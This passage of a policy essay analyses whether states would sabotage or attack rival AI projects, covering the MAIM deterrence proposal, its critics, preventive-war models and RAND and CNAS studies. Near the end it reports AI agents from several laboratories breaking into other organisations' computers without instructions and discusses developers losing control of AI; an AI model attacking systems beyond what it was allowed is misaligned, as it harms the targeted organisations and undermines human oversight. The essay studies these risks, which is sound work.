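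At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards explicitly threatened American companies across the Middle East, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. The next day an Iranian strike set fire to an Amazon site in Bahrain. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed the claim and that Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months.

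Bahrain's interior ministry said after the April attack that it was fighting a fire, but did not name the company. Amazon helped customers move their work to other regions. The American military did not disclose whether the March strikes had affected its operations.

AI may have been part of the reason for choosing these targets. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards said they were attacking data centres that supported enemy military and intelligence operations. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, and analysts interviewed for *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) connected the strikes with AI's growing strategic role. But the Guards' list of companies looks more like a list of famous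 American brands than of military AI suppliers, and Iran was also hitting many other kinds of target in the Gulf. The data centres were commercial sites that hosted services for banks and delivery apps, and were not known for training advanced models. The strikes show that cheap drones can disable a large data centre, but they are weak evidence that a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI project.

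### When states attack and when they hold back

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of decisions about whether to attack nuclear programmes. (Kreps later argued that a short race to AGI could be safer than a long one.) Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state had attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policies diverged. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference.

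The result on earlier fighting is statistically significant. In the version that Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) published a year later, the estimated effect was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Other researchers got the same figure when they reran the original data and code. This confirms the calculation, but the result still rests on a small number of attacks.

The finding about retaliation covers only conventional retaliation, like Iran's in 2025 and 2026, because the sample excludes targets with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's own history also includes governments that decided against an attack because of the likely consequences. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared condemnation as well as war. George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian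 reactor because he expected "severe blowback". In 1994 the United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear plants, but the likely military consequences looked too severe and the two countries made a deal. Fear of the consequences may therefore stop some governments from ordering an attack, even if it does little to stop them from considering one.

*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000. It found that opponents of nuclear-armed states used violence with more restraint, but that states still developing nuclear weapons were more likely to get into crises. The period before the weapons are ready is therefore the dangerous one, which gives a state a reason to hide its programme or finish it quickly.

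There are other exceptions besides the Soviet threats of 1969 and the American talk of preventive war against the Soviet Union. Iraq fired Scud missiles towards Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in 1991 and missed. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian long-range bombers, including some of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Iraq and Ukraine were both already at war, and Ukraine attacked the bombers mainly because they were firing conventional missiles at its cities. These attacks show that a nuclear arsenal does not protect everything a state owns, especially from an enemy with little left to lose.

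### What this means for the United States and China

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the record suggests that neither would lightly bomb the other's AI laboratories. But the record is less reassuring than it looks. States have mostly attacked nuclear programmes before they produced a bomb, partly because the attacks were meant to prevent one. Once a rival has bombs, destroying its reactors no longer serves that purpose. The United States, however, could have thousands of warheads and still not have finished building a superintelligence, so China would have a reason to attack as well as a reason to fear doing so. The nearest precedent is 1969, when the Soviet Union held back from attacking China, which then had a tiny arsenal, whereas China would be facing an American stockpile of 3,700 warheads.

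The statistical findings also suggest that the United States is more likely to attack a Chinese project than China is to attack an American one, since China is the autocracy and the two countries fought each other in Korea. But those findings come from targets without nuclear weapons, so they may not apply at all to China, which has them. Covert sabotage has been less likely than bombing to lead to war, at least when the damage is limited and the attacker can deny responsibility.

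An attacker would also have to consider how much time it would gain. The centrifuges at Natanz were large and fixed in place, and the bombers hit them, but Iran's uranium was portable and its whereabouts are still uncertain. Data centres are also large and fixed in place, but a finished model is even easier to move than uranium, and anyone who has it can copy it. If an American project were a year from success and an attack set it back by six months of work, it would still finish on time if it then worked one and a half times as fast. A foreign missile attack on a country's AI companies would probably also persuade a hesitant government to take control of them.

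## Deterring AI projects by the threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the fear of attack to keep any country from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would expect its rivals to disable any project that came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, so none would attempt such a project.

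### The reasoning and the ladder of responses

Like *The Manhattan Trap*, MAIM assumes that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage even over nuclear powers. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the most likely route to such an advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Rivals would fear that the country running it would gain this advantage, and also that it might lose control of the result, since few people would be checking the work. So they would have a reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or to go wrong.

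Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states already have the means to sabotage AI projects. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The responses escalate from espionage, which shows a government what its rival is doing, to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM*, part of a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosts without endorsing, David Abecassis explains the advantages of starting with the milder responses. The target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker, who can't be sure what will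 work, may find that a small attack is enough.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay by Michael Mazarr that is critical of MAIM, describes deterrence as one of three parts of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy. The others were keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making sure the United States did not fall behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not want to stop AI development altogether.

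Several measures would make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Governments would discuss which activities might provoke sabotage and how they would respond. They would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that suggested they were about to rush to build superintelligence. Later they could verify where each other's chips were and use AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make such inspections possible, because it gives each side a way to stop the other from cheating, which a voluntary pause does not.

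### The case against an American Manhattan Project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected to a Manhattan Project for AI. They argued that its supporters assume rivals would accept permanent inferiority or the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence. They expected rivals to sabotage the project instead, so a project meant to protect the United States would make it less secure. In September 2026, a Common Dreams opinion piece, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, used this argument against the Trump administration and cited the Genesis Mission's comparison of itself to the Manhattan Project. But Genesis is not building superintelligence, so by MAIM's standard it should not provoke an attack.

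That standard concerns what a project does, so private companies could also violate it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. Still, in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use a private laboratory's AGI. A national project would remove that doubt.

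In a commentary published eight days after the proposal, Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage would be self-defence against a bid for total power, and that a rival could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war. General Orvil Anderson used similar reasoning about a hostile bomber force in the 1940s. The weakness in both cases is that the attacker decides for itself what the other side's programme is for.

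### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD, but the two threats have different structures.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Cities and much of the population | An AI project, and at worst other targets too |
| When a state carries it out | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| How clear the trigger is | Usually clear, since sensors detect incoming missiles | Unclear, since analysts must judge how advanced a project is |
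| Whether the target can recover | Not for decades, if ever | Probably, within months or a few years |

The most important difference is timing. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate, so its threat is tested only if another state attacks. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project, and if the rival continues, the state must either attack in peacetime or let the threat lapse. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of mutually assured destruction, because neither side could gain by striking first in the Cold War, whereas under MAIM both sides would always be ready to do so.

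The target's ability to recover also weakens the threat. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a state loses its project whether it gives in or suffers an attack, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 20. If giving in is worth nothing, a state should keep racing unless sabotage is more than 95 per cent likely to work. If giving in is worth 4, because the rival would hold back too, that threshold falls to 75 per cent. MAIM is therefore much more convincing as a way to enforce a mutual pause than as a way to make one country stop while the other carries on.

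Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them:

- an obvious trigger,
- good visibility of what the other side is doing,
- certainty about who attacked,
- a shared understanding of the rules.

They consider the other three doubtful. They don't know whether a state could still respond after an attack, whether its response would work, or whether people would keep control of the AI.

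Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these are the wrong tests. MAIM doesn't require a state to retaliate after an attack, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. This is a fair answer on retaliation, but anonymity conflicts with their aim of using early, mild attacks to show a rival that it is approaching a limit. A laboratory whose training run fails for unknown reasons will learn nothing about Chinese limits, and may blame its engineers. An attacker who wants to send a message has to admit to the attack, and then the target knows whom to punish.

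### Observing a rival's progress

To carry out the threat at the right time, a government has to know how far its rival's project has progressed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can. He argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM relies too much on chips, computing power and data centres, which intelligence agencies can see, and too little on algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data, which they mostly can't. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek had used much less hardware than its American competitors, so counting its chips would have been a poor way to judge its capabilities.

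Arnold also worries about false alarms. China might buy a large number of advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American analysts might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose analysts make 1,000 assessments, and the rival is close to superintelligence in 50 of them. If they detect 80 per cent of these cases and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others, they will give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so any single warning will have about a 30 per cent chance of being right.

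Even a cautious government may have good reason to act on such a warning. If its leaders think domination by a rival would be five times as bad as a needless attack, they should attack whenever the warning is more than about 17 per cent likely to be right. They could therefore start a conflict over a project that probably posed no threat. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* adds that states may recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, which gives them another reason to risk acting too early.

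More espionage would reduce mistakes but create other problems. A spy who can tell how advanced a model is may also be able to steal it, and the victim can't easily distinguish monitoring from theft. Each side might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. Spies would also have to monitor many laboratories, because the work is spread among them. Arnold thinks China has the easier task for now because American companies have poor security, though the United States can learn a good deal from the models Chinese companies publish.

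Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility into rivals' AI projects would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that this uncertainty would frighten governments anyway, but MAIM could still make mistakes more damaging because it gives frightened governments a ready plan and a justification for attacking. Their better argument is that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty.

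Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a working threat to get the inspections. To avoid the problem, it would have to threaten targets it could already identify, perhaps ordinary data centres or even ones unrelated to AI, which he regards as closer to blackmail. The problem may not be entirely circular, because satellites can detect a very large data centre under construction. A government could ask for an inspection at that stage, long before it had evidence of an intelligence recursion, although many such data centres would be for ordinary commercial work.

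### Where to draw a red line

Deterrence also requires states to have some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. He expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and interfere.

A rival that waits for a recursion to begin may act too late. Suppose it needs two months to detect the recursion, one to confirm it and one to prepare a response. It would have two months to spare if the recursion took six months, but would be a month late if it took three. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections of how long a recursion would take range from months to years. But even a small chance of a much faster one would encourage a nervous government to act before any recursion began.

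A laboratory could also approach the line gradually. AI might do half of its research one year and three-quarters the next, and no single change would look large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. It can happen without developers intending it, since a model built to write better commercial software will usually be better at AI research too. MIRI's essay adds that developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do, and that they can improve it considerably after the main training. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to predict a model's abilities better than the people who built it.

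Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on U.S. critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody outside the government knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no enemy seems eager to test the limit. Delaney similarly observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably send more of them if it were sure they wouldn't be shot down.

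These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they involve acts that everyone recognises as hostile. A foreign aircraft over Estonia clearly doesn't belong there, whereas AI companies train better models every day. For a vague threat to deter AI projects, governments would first have to agree that some kinds of AI research are illegitimate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger, and point out that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

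Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are much easier to monitor than research, and a state that caught a violation would have more time to respond. But both states would have to give up or delay many useful applications of AI. This line is close to the limit on training that Katzke and Futerman hoped satellites could help to verify, with sabotage as the punishment for breaking it.

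### Dispersing, hiding and hardening the project

A state that expected sabotage could make its project harder to stop by spreading it across many sites. Suppose it has 40 large data centres and any ten of them can run the project together. An attacker would have to disable 31 of them, compared with only one if the whole project were on a single site.

Even a successful attack might achieve little. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. If they discovered malware, they could switch off machines before it spread to the rest. Abecassis has taken part in simulations in which players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slow down, but he has not seen sabotage, or even physical attacks, stop one. A handful of games can't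 show what real attacks would do, but they illustrate a plausible outcome that MAIM's supporters don't want, in which both sides keep racing and attacking each other.

Defenders of MAIM answer that underground sites, duplicate facilities and strict security would take money and time away from research, so the threat of sabotage could slow a project even if no one carried it out. Delaney adds that an attacker might secretly corrupt a model, or merely claim to have done so, after which the model's owners might not trust it with military work. Defenders also argue that fortification would reveal the owner's intentions. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state that hardened its project and refused all negotiations would give its rivals good reason to consider stronger action.

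But a state may harden its data centres for defensive reasons, such as keeping terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of security, so that other governments could monitor their work and disable it if necessary. The same weakness would let those governments copy the model. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, welcomes this because theft narrows the gap between the two countries and makes an attack less necessary. The Harrises would strongly object, since they would build their national project around protection from Chinese spies.

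The United States would also find it hard to make itself vulnerable on purpose. Mueller points out that American AI belongs to several companies and has many duplicate parts. The government would have to persuade these companies to leave billions of dollars' worth of property open to Chinese attack, and Congress would have to accept this as good policy.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

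Attacking a nuclear power's territory is such a serious step that neither country could be sure the other would take it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many, since it would have to disable only the sites capable of running the dangerous project. But attacking even a few sites would kill people and invite retaliation.

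Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats work. If the policy deters cyberattacks on American infrastructure, it should also make China hesitate to disable American data centres. China could make a similar threat to protect its own laboratories. The example therefore supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point about red lines but weakens the larger proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage.

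Below some level of damage from sabotage, a threat of nuclear retaliation would not be believable. Mueller thinks such a threshold certainly exists, although nobody knows where it is. A cyberattack that ruined a month of training would probably fall below it, but a missile strike on several data centres probably would not. States can therefore threaten minor sabotage much more convincingly than sabotage likely to end a project.

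The country that is behind might still be willing to take the risk. If the United States responded to Chinese sabotage by attacking Chinese AI companies, China would lose a project that was already failing to win the race. Mueller compares this trade to a chess player giving up a rook to capture a queen. To deter the sabotage, the United States would have to threaten something that China valued more than its AI industry, which would raise the danger of a wider war.

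China might also prefer not to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States make the discoveries, copy them, and try to use them better, a strategy that would benefit from keeping American laboratories running. The United States might also fail to believe a real Chinese threat. Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and not acting on them. An American president who assumed that the next one was another bluff might keep racing until China attacked.

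The leader's progress could weaken the threat further. If an American AI became good enough to stop cyberattacks and intercept missiles, China could no longer disable it. China would therefore have to act before that point, on weaker evidence and while the danger still seemed remote, which could create what Mazarr calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### The danger of escalation

Defenders of MAIM hope that states would use its escalation ladder to avoid a larger war. A Chinese cyberattack on one training run would show Washington that Beijing was serious, and the two governments could negotiate before anyone fired a missile. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also be willing to limit its own AI development in return for American restraint. If China kept racing while it sabotaged American projects, Washington would be much more likely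 to retaliate.

Each government would have to interpret the other's steps correctly. AI companies also provide services to banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack that China meant as a limited warning could cause much wider damage. An American president might mistake the attack for the first move in a war over Taiwan. Domestic politics could also make it hard to back down, because opponents would call any agreement reached under threat giving in to blackmail.

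The online essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This is wrong as a general claim, since every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one such equilibrium, though it may require the players to choose at random. It matters more whether there is an equilibrium in which both countries hold back. There could be one if both could detect cheating and sabotage reliably stopped it. If either condition failed, each country might do better by racing in secret.

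Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Some states with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might go straight to war if they saw no other way to stop a rival. Agreed steps and regular talks would be safer than improvised attacks. This is a good reason for governments to discuss the danger, but they could do so without threatening to sabotage each other.

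### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", reverses most of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, try to stay roughly level in AI, and make their data centres and societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. They would prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

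Mazarr bases his proposal on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives gradually, through many small advances, and is far more useful in some fields than in others. Like Fearon, he expects long delays between a discovery and its use. If he is right, no country would suddenly have to choose between attacking and submitting. Terrorists and malfunctioning AI systems would be more urgent dangers than a rival's monopoly, and governments can't deal with either by bombing each other's data centres.

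The case for resilience depends heavily on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. If it couldn't, well-protected data centres would be stabilising, because attacking them would be pointless and risky. If it could, protecting them would be like building a missile shield around a weapon that threatens China's deterrent. China could no longer choose limited sabotage, so it might attack before the protection was ready or turn to more destructive methods. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes would then be hard to keep, and neither country would have much reason to believe it.

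Mueller similarly notes that a country can't both protect its AI projects as fully as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. However, he thinks some measures would help under almost any strategy. Better ways to identify the source of a cyberattack would discourage secret attacks and reduce the chance of blaming the wrong country. Spare capacity would make an AI industry harder to cripple without giving it much new ability to harm others.

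### Whether 2026 made sabotage easier

Minor sabotage of AI projects probably became easier in 2026, but stopping a determined project became harder. The largest data centres grew, which made them easier to find by satellite and more expensive to replace. Iran disabled data centres in the Gulf with cheap drones, but China would have to strike the American mainland and risk nuclear retaliation.

Recent progress in AI has come more from algorithms than from additional computing power. This makes Arnold's observation problem worse and dispersal more effective. In the earlier example, an attacker had to disable 31 of 40 data centres because the project needed ten. If a better algorithm let the project run on five, the attacker would have to disable 36.

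Computing power would still matter during an intelligence recursion, because a country with more chips could run more AI researchers at once. Destroying half the chips would slow the work considerably. But an attacker could not destroy an algorithm that the surviving researchers already knew, and the slowed project might still finish first.

AI has also become much better at hacking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had the hacking ability of a nation state by March, and that in April the company started Project Glasswing to improve defences before others caught up. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous level in its safety policy, in one of its models. Such models could find ways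 into a rival's data centres, but they could also find and repair the same weaknesses first. The country with the best AI gets the most from both uses. MAIM requires the country that is behind to be able to sabotage the leader, so an advance that favours the leader may undermine it.

AI systems also began attacking companies without instructions from any government. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that systems from several laboratories have broken into other organisations' computers. If an American AI agent did this to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could reasonably mistake the accident for deliberate sabotage. A government that had carried out real sabotage could also blame a runaway agent. Wildeford and Delaney had warned about attacks with no clear operator, which now look like a practical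 problem for any strategy that uses small attacks as signals.

The same incidents gave governments better evidence that developers could lose control of AI, which is half of MAIM's case for intervening. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined Elon Musk in calling for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams. If the American government believes this, the threat of sabotage has not yet persuaded it to hold back, and it has given its rivals the same reason to race that MAIM was supposed to remove.

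## Studies of preventive attack over AI

Threats of sabotage have not stopped the race so far, and a government that expects to lose it may consider attacking. In 1995 James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, explained why a government in that position might fight even when a bargain would leave both sides better off. Since 2025 researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have studied whether AI could put the United States or China in that position.

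### Why a declining state might attack

War is destructive, so two governments that agreed on its likely result could both gain by accepting that result without fighting. Fearon's article "Rationalist Explanations for War" describes a case in which they may fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger can make concessions now and promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is the stronger side. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that it leads to war when power shifts a lot in a short time, because the rising state can't concede enough now to make up for what its rival will lose later.

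Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later, such as control of a disputed region in each of two decades. If the declining state goes to war now, it wins both prizes with probability *w* and pays a cost *c*, so war is worth 2*w* − *c*. If it stays at peace, it can get at most 1 now, since the rising state can't concede more than the whole prize, and it expects to keep *v* later. It attacks if 2*w* − *c* is greater than 1 + *v*. (For simplicity, later gains count as much as present ones.)

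For a declining state with a 70 per cent chance of winning and a war cost of 0.2, war is worth 1.2. If it expects to keep only 0.1 later, peace is worth at most 1.1, so it attacks. If it expects to keep 0.4, peace can be worth 1.4, so it doesn't attack. In the first case, both states would gain if the rising state could reliably promise the declining state 0.3 later. The declining state would get 1.3 instead of 1.2, and the rising state would get 0.7 instead of the 0.4 from a war that also cost it 0.2. They fight because the declining state has no reason to believe such a promise.

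Nuclear weapons make such a war much harder to justify. If retaliation raises *c* to 5, war is worth −3.6, and the declining state attacks only if *v* is below −4.6. Losing all of the later prize would still leave it with zero, so to attack, it would have to see losing the AI race as close to annihilation. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones.

Fearon's essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests that *v* would fall much less for a nuclear power, because a state whose weapons can survive an attack can still resist coercion. This is reassuring as long as the threatened state agrees with Fearon that its nuclear force will survive.

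The example also treats an attack as an all-out war, whereas a government might choose a smaller attack and hope to avoid one. Suppose a strike on data centres has a 50 per cent chance of restoring an even balance, which would be worth 0.5 later instead of 0.1. The strike is then worth 0.2 before counting the risk of escalation. If escalation would mean a loss of 5, the attacker should strike only if it thinks that risk is below 4 per cent. But if it values losing the race at −4.5 instead of 0.1, it should accept any risk below 50 per cent. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter a deliberate war without ruling out a limited attack by a government that is very confident of avoiding escalation or very afraid of losing the race.

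### What makes an attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct study of the problem. It examines how developing AGI would affect international politics if rapid progress continued, without trying to predict whether AGI will arrive. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's four variables from a later version: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available forms of attack, their costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

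The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A country that was behind would have time to catch up if AGI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, but it would have more reason to attack if AI could rapidly improve itself and change the military balance before rivals adapted. Mueller has listed four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to confer: irresistible weapons, invulnerable defences, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. These would arrive at different speeds. An economy that grew 30 per cent a year while its rival's stood still would need more than two and a half years to double its relative size, whereas a way to find missile submarines could alter the nuclear balance as soon as it worked.

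An attack would also have to work, and it could do a lot of damage if AGI required enormous computing power in a few data centres. The study recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres, so that no single loss would cripple the work. A national project that put its chips and staff in one secure place would lack this protection. It could use several sites instead, but it would then have to move large amounts of data between them and guard each one.

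How much an attack would harm the attacker depends mainly on whether it would lead to a general war. According to the study, leaders might risk an attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them permanently at an enemy's mercy and that they could prevent this by force without starting such a war. A Chinese leader who feared American AGI intensely but expected any attack on it to end in nuclear war would still have a strong reason to wait.

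The last variable is how leaders expect the rival to use its strength. They may fear armed conflict or demands they could never accept. Canada would presumably find an American lead in AI uncomfortable, but it would not expect the United States to use that lead to destroy it. China has more reason to fear conflict or unacceptable demands, particularly if a project's founding documents promise decisive advantage. A project's stated purpose can therefore affect the risk of attack before the project has produced anything.

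The study finds that the risk is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but understanding it may make them more willing to attack. He concludes that the danger probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

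That overstates the dilemma. A leader could expect AGI to be immensely powerful but also expect armed forces to take years to put it to use, which would reduce the pressure to attack. A leader who feared losing control of AGI might want to stop a rival's project by force, but would also have a reason to accept limits on both countries' projects. It matters which predictions advisers make, and whether they also explain how little an attack might achieve.

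### Stopping a monopoly or keeping one

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They reason from incentives, since there have been no wars over AGI from which to estimate a rate. A low probability could still be a serious risk if the war could be nuclear. A 2 per cent chance of war each year, for example, would add up to almost 10 per cent over five years.

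They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The usual fear about an American national project is the opposite, that China would attack before the project succeeded. One plausible explanation for the finding is that a country with AGI would know how useful it was, while a country trying to prevent AGI could only predict this. A country with AGI could also use it to plan an attack that was more effective or took fewer resources. Most of the Americans who wanted a preventive war in the late 1940s were also trying to keep an advantage they already had.

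If this is right, a national project would need limits on how the government could use a finished system, as well as protection while building it. The Harrises' plan would build the ability to disrupt foreign projects into an American one from the start. That would give a president the means to defend a monopoly, and it would give Beijing reason to think that the most dangerous period might begin when the United States succeeded. A law requiring Congress to approve any attack on a foreign AI project could slow the decision, but Beijing might doubt that a president would obey it.

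Uncertainty could make leaders more or less likely to attack, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on the AGI race. In the example without nuclear weapons, suppose leaders think *v* will probably be 0.4 but might be −1 if AGI proves decisive. A 15 per cent chance of the worse outcome is enough to make war the better choice. But if they are also less sure that an attack would succeed, and lower *w* from 0.7 to 0.6, peace becomes the better choice again. Intelligence that made a rival's project look more advanced might therefore not lead to an attack if it also showed that the project would be hard to stop.

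Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, considered ways AI could lead to war besides preventive attack in "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", a July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mueller develops the reasoning in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. AI would first have to give leaders a motive for war, perhaps by making them insecure, overconfident or confused, and deterrence would then have to fail. Hostility between states has always been common but has rarely led to war, so Mueller doesn't see why wars over AI should be harder to deter than others, unless leaders believe AI has made the world much more dangerous.

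That is a large exception, because the RAND study finds the risk of attack highest when leaders hold such beliefs. Mueller is most confident about deterring major wars between great powers, because the harm from such wars is obvious. He is more worried about small or deniable attacks, which look safer and can grow into larger conflicts.

### What players do in simulations

Simulations can show how people reason under pressure. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams typically represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers have grown more worried about this. They also found that companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but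 often gave it a low priority internally.

These results don't necessarily contradict Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly, because that finding comes from comparing the incentives in different scenarios, while the game shows what some players did. Players also don't face the consequences of a war, and a game that lasts a few hours may reward bold moves. The games are better evidence that people find the argument for attacking persuasive than of how often a government would act on it.

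RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise whose scenario, Two Moonshots, includes a Chinese programme to build AGI. In the second turn, a leading American company crosses a performance threshold that it says represents AGI and asks for direct government support. The participants realised they had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable were true. They wanted the government to build its own understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and to agree on ways of working with companies.

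This matters for a national project because the companies asking for public money would also be a main source of advice about how close AGI was. A company might exaggerate its progress to win support, and a foreign government could believe it. Government scientists who could test a model themselves would help the United States avoid launching a crash programme based on a company's exaggerated claim. They would also help officials decide whether a Chinese announcement was credible enough to justify a response.

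### The advice to rehearse an intervention

Most of this research assumes that the United States leads and China might attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August and written by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, also considers what the United States should do if China gets ahead. It divides the competition into four phases:

1. both countries are pursuing AGI,
2. one country is on the cusp of it,
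3. one country has it and the other doesn't,
4. both countries have it.

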